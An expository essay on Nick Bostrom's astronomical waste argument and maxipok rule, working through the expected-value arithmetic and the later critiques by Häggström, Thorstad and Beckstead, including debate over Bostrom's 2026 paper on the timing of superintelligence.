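# Nick Bostrom's astronomical waste argument and the maxipok rule

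## The 2003 argument: why safety outweighs speed

In 2003, Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, published "Astronomical Waste", a short paper in *Utilitas* about what is lost by settling space later rather than sooner. Astronomical waste is the value lost while the resources of the reachable universe, such as starlight, go unused. Bostrom argued that this loss is enormous, but that a utilitarian should care far more about whether humanity settles space at all than about when. The argument supports maxipok, his rule of thumb that altruists should maximize the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, which he introduced in 2002 and restated in 2013. The argument also became one of the sources of longtermism, the view that effects on the long-term future are a key moral priority. Strong longtermism is the further claim that these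 effects matter most in the most important decisions.

The argument draws on three ideas from ethics and decision theory. The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, so a 1 percent chance of saving a thousand lives counts as much as saving ten for certain. Total utilitarianism is the view that we should maximize the sum of well-being, counting lives that would exist only because of our choices. On a person-affecting view, our obligations are mainly to people who exist or will exist anyway, and failing to create a happy person is no loss in itself.

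The term "existential risk" was new at the time. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorted risks by how many people they affect and how severely. A stolen car, for example, is a personal and endurable harm, while a genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are both global and terminal, meaning that the outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A conventional world war would not qualify, however horrible, because humanity could recover from it. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) restated the definition, specifying that the extinction must be premature and the lost potential must be for desirable development. When an existential risk comes true, the event is called an existential catastrophe.

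### The size of the waste

Bostrom's estimate covers only the Virgo Supercluster, the gathering of galaxies to which the Milky Way belongs. He puts its stars at about 10¹³. With mature technology, he supposes, a civilization could use the energy of each star to run 10⁴² computer operations per second, and he takes a human brain to perform about 10¹⁷. If a computer that reproduces the workings of a brain also has the brain's experiences, the number of human-like minds that the supercluster could sustain at one time is

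10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸.

If each of these minds lives for a hundred years, every century of delay forgoes about 10³⁸ lives. A century has roughly three billion seconds, so the loss is about 3 × 10²⁸ lives per second. Bostrom gives the figure as roughly 10²⁹.

Many people doubt that software could have experiences, so Bostrom also gives an estimate for biological humans. He assumes that each star supports 10¹⁰ people, somewhat more than Earth does now. That makes 10²³ people alive at once, and by the same division the loss comes to over 10¹³ lives per second. The two estimates differ by fifteen orders of magnitude, but the gap matters little because the size of the future cancels out of the comparison that follows.

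### From speed to safety

A total utilitarian who considered only the ten trillion potential lives lost with each second of delay would put all resources into faster technology, because settling space even a moment sooner would do more good than any charity on Earth.

But the same reasoning that makes delay expensive makes extinction more expensive still, and the two costs share a unit. Let V be the value of the whole future if settlement begins now, and let that value accrue evenly over T years. A delay of d years then costs the fraction d/T of V. An existential catastrophe costs all of V, so lowering its probability by one percentage point is worth 0.01V. The two balance when

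d/T = 0.01, or d = 0.01T.

V cancels, so if T is a billion years, reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years. Bostrom writes "over 10 million years", and two reasons support the "over". Galaxies last for billions of years, so T is probably larger. A delay also loses value only if humanity survives, so the expected loss is smaller whenever survival is in doubt. The delays that anyone can cause or prevent, meanwhile, last years or decades.

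The formula rests on three assumptions. The first is a steady flow of value. If the early years were the rich ones, say because more stars were then burning, a given delay would lose more than d/T of the total value. The second is a fixed end date. If civilization instead lasted T years from whenever it started, a late start would lose almost nothing. The third, which matters most in practice, is that the delay lowers the risk. A one-point gain in safety would justify a delay of up to 10 million years, but waiting has dangers of its own and may not produce that gain. In the 2013 paper Bostrom reports that people who have studied the question typically put total existential risk this century at 10 to 20 percent. The lower figure, spread evenly, is about a tenth of a point each year. A pause that left this background risk unchanged would cancel a one-point gain in about a decade. Much of the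 danger comes from new technologies, so a pause might reduce it too, but whether it would is an empirical question outside the formula.

Cosmology offers an independent check. The expansion of space is accelerating, so distant galaxies are moving beyond the reach of anything that could leave Earth, even at the speed of light. Ord (2021) calculated in *The Edges of Our Universe* that each year of delay puts about three galaxies out of reach, out of some 20 billion now reachable, and that the reachable volume shrinks by about one part in 5 billion a year.

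| Delay | Value lost if it accrues evenly over a billion years | Reachable galaxies lost, according to Ord |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 part in a billion | 1 part in 5 billion |
| 1 million years | 0.1% | about 0.02% |
| 10 million years | 1% | about 0.2% |
| 100 million years | 10% | about 2% |
| 1 billion years | 100% | about 20% |

By this measure, a percentage point of risk is worth about 50 million years of delay, five times Bostrom's figure. The two calculations measure different losses, since Bostrom counts the time during which stars burn unused and Ord counts galaxies permanently lost. A longer horizon would not raise the exchange rate indefinitely, because the shrinking of the reachable universe sets a tighter limit. The smallest stars may burn for trillions of years, and with T set at a trillion years, the simple formula would equate one point of risk with a delay of 10 billion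 years. By then, about 80 percent of the galaxies would be out of reach. The proportions hardly change for spacecraft travelling at 2 percent of light speed or faster, but they do depend on the standard cosmological model. If the universe's expansion turned out not to accelerate, the analysis would need to be redone.

In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) agrees with Bostrom that the loss from delay should be judged in relative terms. Whole galaxies are receding, but the relative loss is slow, so it gives little reason for haste. The entry on astronomical waste at the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, estimates that ten years of delay might lose a billionth of all attainable value. A 0.1 percent risk of existential catastrophe over the same period means an expected loss of a thousandth, a million times as much. The entry also notes that several later writers use "astronomical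 waste" to mean the value that extinction would destroy, although Bostrom coined the phrase for the smaller loss caused by delay.

### Which moral assumptions matter

The calculation assumes perfect aggregation (two equally good lives are worth exactly twice as much as one) and no time-discounting (a life counts the same whenever someone lives it). Bostrom says that both assumptions can be relaxed. Relaxing the first strengthens the case for safety over speed. If each additional life adds a little less value than the one before, a delay loses only the least valuable part of the total, while extinction still loses all of it. But the case for safety over present-day causes such as curing a disease becomes weaker, because the future as a whole is then worth less.

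Discounting the future weakens the argument. At a constant rate of 1 percent a year, delaying the whole future by one year removes about 1 percent of its present value, so reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of only one year, rather than 10 million. The same reduction justifies a century's delay only if the rate is below about 0.01 percent a year. The argument therefore holds with a very low discount rate, or one that falls over time, but not with the constant rates of several percent that economists often apply. Most utilitarians reject such discounting in ethics because they think a person's suffering or joy matters just as much if it comes later.

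The argument relies more on a further assumption than on either of these. Bostrom makes it explicit in the 2013 paper, where he says that the value of a life does not depend on whether the person already exists or does not exist yet. Person-affecting views deny this.

### If only existing people count

If we exclude lives that would exist only because of our choices, nearly all of the 10³⁸ disappear. Delay could still harm people now alive, because the technology needed to settle the stars might also let them live for a very long time, and anyone who dies before it arrives would miss that benefit. Extinction would kill everyone now alive. Existing people therefore have a large stake in both speed and safety, and the 2003 paper offers person-affecting utilitarians only a modified version of its conclusion.

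In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) applied this trade-off to artificial intelligence. He weighed whether people should hasten or slow the development of superintelligence, which he defined as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. Bostrom (2026) returns to the question with explicit models in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He considers only the interests of people alive today, and compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal.

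The simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence at once and never launching it. Without it, people have on average 40 years left, roughly a global life expectancy of 73 minus a median age of a little over 30. With it, medicine holds everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If the launch carries a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

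(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

Rearranging gives x < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. This break-even risk depends on how much life a success would add. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the break-even risk would be one in three. Improving the quality of life as well as its length raises the break-even risk, but not by much once it is close to 100 percent. Doubling the quality of life would raise it from 97 percent to 98.6.

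Bostrom next asks how long to delay the launch while safety research reduces the risk. Each year of waiting makes the launch safer, but some people lose their chance of reaching the new era. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent of its current level each year, his formula puts the best launch date just under nine years away, when the risk has dropped to 32 percent. At this rate of progress, the best time to launch is as soon as the risk is 32 percent or lower, so if it started at 20 percent, the formula would give immediate launch.

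These results differ from the 2003 paper's because the two papers apply the same method but measure the loss from delay against different totals. For the total utilitarian, a year of delay loses a billionth of the value at stake, so reducing risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years. In the 2026 model, existing people lose about one fortieth of their chance to benefit with each year of delay, because about one in forty of them dies. The same reduction in risk is then worth roughly five months of delay when the initial risk is low.

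In later versions of the model, preferring benefits sooner generally postpones the launch if the new life is merely longer, but can hasten it if that life is also much better. Reluctance to gamble with one's remaining years postpones it. In the most realistic versions, safety research goes fastest just after a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then test the real system, and the best plan is often to reach that point quickly and pause there for a few months or years. Bostrom summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", and adds that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He also lists ways a badly run pause could backfire, including secret military development and a temporary ban that becomes permanent.

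The 2026 paper does not retract the 2003 conclusion. It leaves the impersonal perspective, which counts possible future generations, for later work. A footnote restates the earlier result that very long delays can be optimal from that perspective if they lower existential risk. The 10-million-year figure always depended on the same condition.

### The quarrel over the 2026 paper

Bostrom's new paper dismayed some of his admirers. In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström counts Bostrom among the thinkers who have most influenced his views on AI, but calls the paper's position abhorrent. He finds its exclusive focus on people alive today very uncharacteristic of Bostrom. He also suspects that this focus is a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom answer objections by saying he was only exploring one moral view, while readers still take away a case for rushing.

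Häggström also doubts that the model captures what living people want. He writes that if you asked ordinary people what chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, their answer would be nowhere near 95 percent, or even 1 percent. He also complains that the paper does not discuss consent. He would require at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone took such a gamble. The surgery comparison makes this omission hard to overlook, since surgeons ask for consent before operating, and this operation would be performed on billions of patients who may disagree about whether they want it.

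Commenters on the forum where Bostrom also posted the paper raised a related difficulty. One pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom allows the probability of doom to stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. The model then treats a 97 percent chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97 percent of people, with 1,400 years of life for the rest. Almost anyone would call the second option monstrous. But for anyone who cares even slightly about future generations, the first is worse, because under the second the survivors can rebuild.

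Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, and was never meant to show that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. It leaves out the distribution of benefits and people's aversion to risk, which is why more elaborate models follow. He added that going out and killing people may differ morally from allowing a technology to proceed, even where the numbers match. His account of the mathematics is right, but the paper's language is less careful, which gives some basis to Häggström's worry about how people will read it. The table of break-even values is headed "Acceptable AI-risk", and the abstract describes high probabilities of catastrophe as often worth accepting.

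Other commenters pointed to omissions in the models. Medicine might lengthen lives considerably without superintelligence, and Bostrom agreed that such progress would be a good reason to wait longer. The paper includes a scenario in which mortality falls sharply before launch, but does not estimate how likely that is. It also has no term for outcomes worse than death, such as permanent subjection to whoever controls the new systems. Adding one would lower the tolerable risk, perhaps by a lot.

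The deepest disagreement was about whether existing people care what happens after them. If they do, a model of their interests that omits humanity's survival is incomplete. Critics cited climate policy and nuclear waste storage as signs of such concern. Bostrom countered that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on either, and often leave later generations with the debt. Both observations can be true, and the model is sensitive to even modest concern. One commenter proposed that people might give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. In the example with an initial risk of 50 percent, this moves the latest acceptable launch from about nine years away to about 22, and cuts the risk at launch from 32 percent to about 16.

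Bostrom told the forum that he would not endorse the person-affecting stance as the whole truth about ethics. He sees it as one view that might be represented in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly in which delegates for rival ethical theories bargain over what to do. The obvious alternative is to add the theories' verdicts together, but if future lives have any fixed weight, the populations in the 2003 estimate then outweigh everything else. In a parliament, the interests of living people remain represented however many future people are possible.

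## The 2013 paper: the maxipok rule and what it covers

In 2003 Bostrom weighed safety against speed. In 2013 he argued more broadly that reducing existential risk should be a dominant consideration whenever we act from concern for humankind as a whole. Maxipok puts this into practice. Its 2013 wording is to "maximize the probability of an 'OK outcome'", meaning one without existential catastrophe. The 2002 wording was almost identical, with "okay" for "OK" and "disaster" for "catastrophe". Bostrom also called it "a kind of satisficing rule" in 2002, a phrase missing from the 2013 paper. To satisfice is to settle for what is good enough. Maxipok maximizes a probability, but it satisfices over outcomes because every outcome without existential catastrophe counts the same.

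Bostrom writes that maxipok is at best "a rule of thumb or a prima facie suggestion", meaning that it holds unless a stronger reason overrides it. He grants that there are moral ends besides preventing existential catastrophe. He argues that the rule is useful for setting priorities because altruism is scarce and people waste much of it on projects that feel good and achieve little.

Bostrom also distinguishes maxipok from maximin, the principle of choosing the action with the best worst case. No action removes existential risk entirely. For example, a change in the vacuum of space, triggered in a remote galaxy a billion years ago, could in theory destroy us at any moment. The worst case is therefore extinction whatever we do, so maximin favors the action that would be best if extinction were imminent, which Bostrom says is to party. Maxipok takes into account how likely the worst case is,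 so it still favors precautions that cannot guarantee safety.

### How much a catastrophe would destroy

The case for giving existential risk so much weight begins with a thought experiment that the philosopher Derek Parfit published in 1984. Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believes most people see the greater difference between peace and the 99 percent war, but he thinks the difference between the two wars is much greater.

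Most people would be right if only deaths mattered, because with eight billion people alive, the 99 percent war would kill 7.92 billion and total war only 80 million more. But civilization is a few thousand years old and Earth should remain habitable for at least another billion, so survivors of the 99 percent war could have nearly all of human history ahead of them. This assumes that they recover. If they never did, the 99 percent war would itself be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition.

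Bostrom turns the comparison into numbers. A billion people living on Earth for a billion years would have 10¹⁸ years of life between them, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. That is more than a million times the death toll of Parfit's 99 percent war. Lowering existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, then saves an expected

10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives.

Settling space raises the total. Bostrom puts the potential of the reachable universe at 10³⁴ years of biological human life, or 10⁵⁴ years for minds running on computers, which makes 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. (The 2003 estimates covered a single supercluster and counted only losses from delay.) Suppose the figure of 10⁵² has only a 1 percent chance of being right, and that we lower the risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰. The expected gain is

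10⁵² × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives.

Bostrom describes this gain as a hundred billion times the value of a billion lives, or 10²⁰ lives, which understates his own result by a factor of ten billion. He also equates 10⁵⁴ years of simulated life with 10⁷¹ computer operations. At his rate of 10¹⁷ operations per second for one brain, 10⁷¹ operations would simulate 10⁵⁴ seconds, and 10⁵⁴ years would take about 3 × 10⁷⁸ operations. The figure in years agrees with his other inputs, so neither error weakens the argument. He writes that one might conclude that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk is worth more than certainly saving a billion lives.

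### Four classes of catastrophe

Under maxipok, survival of the human species is neither necessary nor sufficient for an OK outcome. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life. If our descendants changed themselves so much that they were no longer *Homo sapiens*, the result might be very good, and he suggests that permanently ruling out such a change could itself be a catastrophe. Only one of his four classes of existential catastrophe is defined by extinction.

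**Human extinction** counts as an existential catastrophe if it happens before technological maturity, the stage at which productive capability and control over nature are close to the feasible maximum. One of Bostrom's 2002 examples is an engineered virus that spreads for a long time before it causes symptoms, then kills nearly everyone infected.

In **permanent stagnation**, humanity survives but never reaches maturity. Civilization might collapse and never recover, or collapse and recover repeatedly. It might also level off, for instance under a world government that blocks further technological change and uses surveillance to make itself impossible to overthrow. Even a billion years of comfortable life on Earth, with technology a little better than today's, would qualify. This is in tension with the arithmetic above, because the 10¹⁶ lives used to illustrate how much extinction would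 destroy could themselves make up a history of permanent stagnation. They amount to one part in 10³⁶ of the larger estimate.

**Flawed realization** means reaching technological maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". In Bostrom's best-known example, machines replace biological minds but have no conscious experience, leaving a rich and capable civilization with nobody to enjoy it. The category also includes civilizations that start well but are doomed to decay, as when rival factions burn up cosmic resources in a race to claim them.

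**Subsequent ruination** is the loss of a future that had begun well, for example through an attack by hostile extraterrestrials. Bostrom includes it for completeness, because people today can do little about events after maturity except make sure that humanity reaches it in good condition. He counts a civilization as a success if it realizes a reasonably large part of its potential before dying with the universe.

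The 2002 paper had sorted the risks into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers, and there too only the bangs were extinctions.

### How bad is "dismally"?

Bostrom explains "irremediably" as "cannot feasibly be subsequently put right", which is reasonably clear. A future is "dismally" flawed if it allows only a small part of the value that humanity could otherwise have realized. He does not say how small, though what the rule covers depends heavily on this.

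If the threshold for an OK outcome is 1 percent of the achievable value, a future that reaches 2 percent is already OK, and raising it to 90 percent counts for nothing under maxipok. If the threshold is 50 percent, the same change turns a catastrophe into a success. With a low threshold, following maxipok mostly means preventing disasters. With a high one, it means bringing about an excellent civilization, which is a different project and might need different people. The vagueness of the threshold would do little harm if almost all possible futures were either close to worthless or close to the best achievable, a claim at the center of the 2026 debate. If many lie in between, maxipok leaves out differences in value that may be larger than anything humanity has yet achieved. Nick Beckstead's 2013 objection starts from this problem.

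The rule also doesn't distinguish among outcomes that are not OK, so a quick extinction and an eternity of torture count equally as failures. Bostrom mentions that some states may be much worse than nonexistence, but leaves them aside. He does allow that one existential catastrophe could be beneficial if it prevented a worse one, in which case following maxipok to the letter would be a mistake.

### Reasons that need no large numbers

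Bostrom argues that uncertainty about what is valuable supports the maxipok rule, even though the rule depends on judging whole futures. If we may be wrong about our ultimate aims, we should keep our options open and improve our ability to choose among them. That means reaching a state with better judgment, better global coordination and more powerful technology, without corrupting our values. Extinction would remove every option, and so would permanent commitment to a mistaken ideal. Bostrom imagines a reliable genie who grants humanity one wish for its future. Choosing the wish unwisely would be an existential risk even if everyone agreed on it.

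Keeping options open can require change, which Bostrom illustrates by comparing humanity to a rocket in midair. The rocket could burn just enough fuel to hover, but it would eventually run out and crash, so its best policy is to burn fuel faster for a while and escape Earth's gravity.

Other reasons to prevent existential catastrophe come from outside utilitarianism. The philosopher Robert Adams, whom Bostrom quotes, sees the human future as a vast shared project to which we owe some loyalty. We may also have a duty to our ancestors to pass on what they gave us, and an existential catastrophe would frustrate many strong preferences of people now alive. These reasons make preventing catastrophe important, but not 10³⁰ times as important as anything else. Most also apply more directly to extinction or collapse than to a failure to settle the galaxies. Adams's project, for example, could continue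 for a very long time on one planet.

### Thorstad's objection

The calculation with 10¹⁶ lives assumes that averting a catastrophe secures the whole billion years. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, objects that humanity must survive every later century too. A billion years is ten million centuries, and even a 10⁻⁸ chance of surviving them all requires an average risk below about 1.8 in a million per century (Thorstad gives 1.6). Many people who worry about existential risk put this century's risk between 15 and 20 percent. If every century is as dangerous as this one, reducing humanity's *total* risk by 10⁻⁸ would take an enormous improvement, most of it made by people not yet born.

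A simple model in Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* (2023), which builds on work by Ord, shows what remains within our power. Let each century that humanity survives be worth v, and let each carry the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20 percent, the entire future is worth only four centuries. Now suppose that we cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leave all later risks as they were. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Survival brings this century's value, v, plus a future that looks exactly as the whole future looked before, so it is worth

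v + v(1 − r)/r = v/r.

Multiplying the two gives the gain:

fr × v/r = fv.

Halving this century's risk does as much good when the risk is 2 percent as when it is 20 percent, and eliminating the risk, whatever its level, gains the value of one century. In Bostrom's Earth-bound case, with a billion lives per century and a constant risk of 20 percent, lowering this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ saves an expected 50 lives rather than a hundred million.

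Assuming that later centuries will be better raises the value of reducing risk, but not always by much. Suppose the risk is 20 percent per century. If value grows with the cube of time, as it might if settlers spread through space in every direction, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 60 present centuries. If value stays constant, cutting the risk in every century by a tenth is worth only five-ninths of a present century. Thorstad concludes that people who think existential risk is high have unknowingly been arguing against the astronomical importance of reducing it.

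He takes most seriously the reply that we live in a "time of perils", in which risk is high now but will soon fall and stay low. The table gives his results for cutting this century's risk by one tenth, if risk stays at 20 percent until the dangerous period ends. The unit is the value of one present century.

| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
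| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

The gain is large only if the period of danger is short and the safety afterward is nearly complete. Another assumption behind the table is that a safe century is worth no more than the present one. If it were worth a thousand times as much, the 160 in the bottom row would become about 160,000.

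### Will the danger pass?

Bostrom gives three reasons to expect low risk after technological maturity. Self-sustaining colonies would protect humanity from any disaster confined to one planet. Fewer dangerous technologies would remain to be discovered. And a mature civilization would be superintelligent, or have superintelligent advisers, so it could foresee dangers and plan against them.

Thorstad doubts that space colonies would do much to reduce existential risk. They would help against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the risk from all natural causes over the next century at about one in ten thousand, compared with one in six for existential risk overall. A small Mars settlement could do little to stop a hostile superintelligence that had taken over Earth, and colonies far enough away to be safe are many millennia off. The point about undiscovered technologies is stronger than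 it looks because it counters the suspicion that more powerful inventions must always bring more danger, though it doesn't address weapons that people already know how to build.

Thorstad's case has a gap on superintelligence. He doubts that humanity will simply grow wise enough to end the time of perils, but in a footnote he sets aside the argument that artificial intelligence could end it, as too complicated for the space he has. Bostrom's optimism depends most on that argument. Neither side has shown what the risk will be a thousand years from now, and predicting a constant 20 percent risk forever is as bold as predicting near-perfect safety.

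In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) uses this uncertainty to argue against Thorstad. The blogger supposes a 10 percent chance that a state of almost no risk is possible, and a 10 percent chance that humanity, having averted one catastrophe, would avoid the others long enough to reach it. Together these probabilities divide the value of reducing risk by a hundred, which makes little difference to a number like 10⁵². The probability of a long future would have to shrink as fast as its value grows to cancel stakes of that size, and someone unsure of Thorstad's model cannot be confident that it does.

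The reply works against the simple model because models in which the future is long dominate an average over several models. It is a weaker defense of any particular estimate, since its 10 percent figures are only illustrations. Thorstad also argues that a region's capacity is a poor guide to how many people will live there. He cites a projection in which fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born. Bentham's Bulldog answers in the same way, that even a 1 percent chance of filling the available space lowers the estimate only by another factor of a hundred.

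### Tiny probabilities and terrible acts

An argument that still holds after any number of such discounts prompts a different worry. In Pascal's mugging, a stranger promises an astronomical reward in exchange for your wallet. However little you believe him, he can raise the offer until handing over the wallet maximizes expected value. Bostrom wrote a well-known version, and Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* presents one in which the mugger draws on research into existential risk. Bostrom's calculation with 10⁻²⁰ has the same structure. In a note to the 2013 paper, he acknowledges that extremely small chances and infinite values pose unresolved problems, which he leaves for discussion elsewhere.

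Most practical cases for reducing existential risk do not depend on such tiny probabilities. In *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, Gregory Lewis (2022) points out that we routinely insure against one-in-a-million risks, which are very different from a chance of 10⁻²⁰. Haydn Belfield (2021), in *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'*, thinks that good policies such as arms control could cut existential risk by 1 to 10 percent. If we use the Earth-only figure of 10¹⁶ lives, assume a 1 percent chance that averting a catastrophe now leads to that future, and lower this century's risk by one percentage point, the expected gain is still 10¹² lives, with no probability in the calculation below 1 percent.

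Bostrom's arithmetic can seem to justify atrocities even when the probabilities are ordinary. In his 2016 book *Here Be Dragons*, Olle Häggström imagines the head of the CIA telling the US president that an unidentified lunatic somewhere in Germany is building a doomsday weapon, with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying humanity. A president who accepts Bostrom's arithmetic may conclude that he should kill everyone in Germany with a nuclear attack, because a millionth of 10¹⁶ lives is ten billion, and Germany has a little over 80 million people. In Thorstad's constant-risk version of the same future, reducing this century's risk by a millionth saves only about 5,000 lives, so the attack is absurd. But it would be uncomfortable if our only objection to annihilating Germany were a forecast about later centuries.

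Häggström notes that the attack might itself raise the risk of global nuclear war by more than one in a million, though he doubts that every leader would grasp this. Bostrom similarly warns that people could use talk of speculative risks to excuse aggression or oppressive security measures, and so increase existential risk overall. In 2002 he did defend preemptive force against a country that insisted on developing a technology likely to destroy the world. But he required that persuasion had failed, that catastrophe was highly probable, and that no more force was used than necessary, and the attack on Germany meets none of these conditions.

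These caveats rule out the bombing in practice but do not explain why it would be wrong if the side effects were harmless and the sums correct. Belfield replies that every form of consequentialism faces this objection, and that concern for future generations does not depend on utilitarianism. Häggström himself answers that some acts are forbidden however much future value is at stake. Bostrom admits that there are other moral ends, which leaves room for such a prohibition, but he does not say what should happen when one of those ends conflicts with protecting 10¹⁶ lives.

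## From 2013 to 2025: the case for improving the future as well as securing it

A person can accept Bostrom's estimates of the future's size and still reject maxipok. In May 2013 Nick Beckstead, a philosopher whose doctoral thesis that year was about shaping the far future, proposed an adjustment to the astronomical waste argument. He used that name for the whole case for putting existential risk first, and laid it out in six steps:

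1. Humanity's expected influence on the future is astronomically large.
2. If so, the expected value of the future is astronomically large too.
3. If the future is worth that much, what matters most is maximizing humanity's long-term potential.
4. Some of our actions reduce existential risk, in expectation, by more than a ridiculously small amount.
5. If potential matters most and we can reduce the risk, the best action depends mainly on how much each option reduces existential risk.
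6. So the best action depends mainly on that.

Beckstead objects to step 5. Bostrom had argued that reducing existential risk matters more than two other ways of doing good. The first is providing what Beckstead calls proximate benefits, which are short-run and fairly predictable, such as curing a child's blindness. The second is speeding up development, as Edison did by inventing the light bulb sooner than someone else would have. Beckstead adds trajectory changes, which are lasting changes in how well the future goes. Averting an existential catastrophe is an extreme example, and the writing of the US Constitution is a smaller one. The Constitution counts because its drafters could easily have written a different document, and the one they wrote is hard to amend.

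Bostrom's arithmetic doesn't justify focusing only on extinction. If the future holds 10¹⁶ lives, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million saves an expected ten billion of them, and making the same future permanently one-millionth better is worth about as much. Beckstead grants that extinction would be far worse than a flaw of that size, but which problem is better to work on also depends on how hard each is to solve and how many people are already trying.

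Beckstead therefore replaces the last three steps. The new steps are that some of our actions change the world's trajectory by more than a ridiculously small amount (4′); that if potential matters most and we can change the trajectory, the best action depends mainly on how each option changes it (5′); and that the best action therefore does depend mainly on this (6′). This version is harder to deny than the original, because averting catastrophe is itself a trajectory change, but he admits that it is less focused.

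Beckstead thought the new version favored broad work, such as improving education, science and political institutions. Nobody could have predicted the long-run effects of Jesus's life, and if valuable changes are that unpredictable, plans should not depend on forecasting them. But unpredictability counts against broad work too, because someone who cannot tell which changes will last also has little idea whether better schools will improve the distant future or merely alter it. Beckstead acknowledged that any estimate of such effects would be very speculative.

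In a later piece for the Global Priorities Project, a research group in the effective altruism movement, Beckstead argued that his version also relies on weaker moral assumptions. He borrowed a case from Parfit in which a community uses up its resources, so that people live slightly better for two centuries and much worse for many centuries afterwards. The choice also changes who has children and when, so the people in the bad centuries would never have existed if the community had conserved its resources. If their lives are still worth living, depletion has harmed nobody. Yet almost everyone thinks conservation matters, and it seems to matter a hundred times as much if a hundred times as many lives are at stake. Someone who sees no value in creating future people may therefore still care a great deal about how well they live. A strict defender of a person-affecting view can deny this, but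 must then say that conservation is unimportant.

### Bostrom's reply

Beckstead sent his argument to Bostrom before publishing it, and Bostrom replied with an e-mail that he suggested posting with the argument. He wrote that we can always make a principle more likely to be correct by weakening it, until we are left with "do what is best" and "perfect sterility". To find a fruitful principle, he argued, we have to look at the world as well as at our concepts.

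Maxipok, Bostrom continued, already covers many trajectory changes, because permanent confinement to a radically suboptimal state is an existential catastrophe, which his 2013 paper called "flawed realization". The importance of less drastic changes depends on how the value of possible futures is distributed. The concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. If their value varies continuously across a wide range, we need a more complicated calculation. Bostrom gave two reasons to expect a sharp division: extinction is close to all-or-nothing, and many sufficiently good civilizations might approach the best possible path over time.

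He also allowed for exceptions. He thought it was obviously important to reduce the chance of futures worse than nothing. He also noted that global values and coordination might vary more or less continuously, and that the long-run outcome might vary with them. How much this matters depends partly on unsettled questions about what is valuable, so he suggested aiming for a civilization that we could trust to answer those questions well, or to find acceptable compromises where they have no answer. Finally, he pointed out that maxipok does not favor direct methods, such as asteroid defense, over indirect ones. Better education might be the best way to reduce existential risk, so a preference for broad work is no objection to the rule. Beckstead added a note to his post clarifying this.

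It is only partly fair to call Beckstead's version sterile, because it still tells people not to choose by short-run benefits alone. Bostrom's better point is that a rule of thumb can leave out considerations that seldom matter. But whether they seldom matter is an empirical question, and Bostrom suggested only as "a thought" that good civilizations converge. Beckstead replied that unless we are highly confident in this convergence, the size of the future cannot by itself show that reducing existential risk is better than making other lasting improvements.

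### Thresholds and lasting flaws

Beckstead also posted his argument on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and artificial intelligence. Its founder, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, found the post too abstract. He argued that maxipok depends on features of the actual risks as well as on large numbers, and that those risks have many thresholds. Parfit's comparison is one example, since killing the last thousand people is much worse than killing everyone else. Yudkowsky expected superintelligence to involve another threshold. If its designers gave it a good enough method for working out what it ought to value, it could correct their remaining mistakes; otherwise, almost everything of value would be lost. He called the future a "pass-fail test" on building such a system before some other event made that impossible.

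Beckstead agreed that there might be such thresholds. But he also thought it plausible that power would stay divided, through markets or democracies, in which case small differences could persist because no single system would exist to remove them.

Another commenter doubted that such changes would persist, arguing that our descendants will be far more capable than we are and can repair anything except extinction. Changes to the English language or the New York subway, on this view, will not matter in five thousand years. The commenter granted that a tyranny that could enforce itself forever would matter, but said it already counts as an existential catastrophe. The commenter asked for an example of a flaw that later people could never fix, that was serious even compared with extinction, that was not an existential catastrophe, and that we could influence as predictably as we can prevent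 one.

Beckstead suggested three candidates:

- **Resource shares.** A civilization might divide up new resources according to wealth. If the people who would use them well are poor, part of the potential is lost.
- **Entrenched constitutions.** A legal system might favor some groups inefficiently and require a large supermajority to change, which never forms.
- **Standards.** An inferior technical standard might spread so widely that switching costs more than it is worth, as may be true of the customary units used in the United States. Beckstead expected any single case to cost only a tiny fraction of the future's value.

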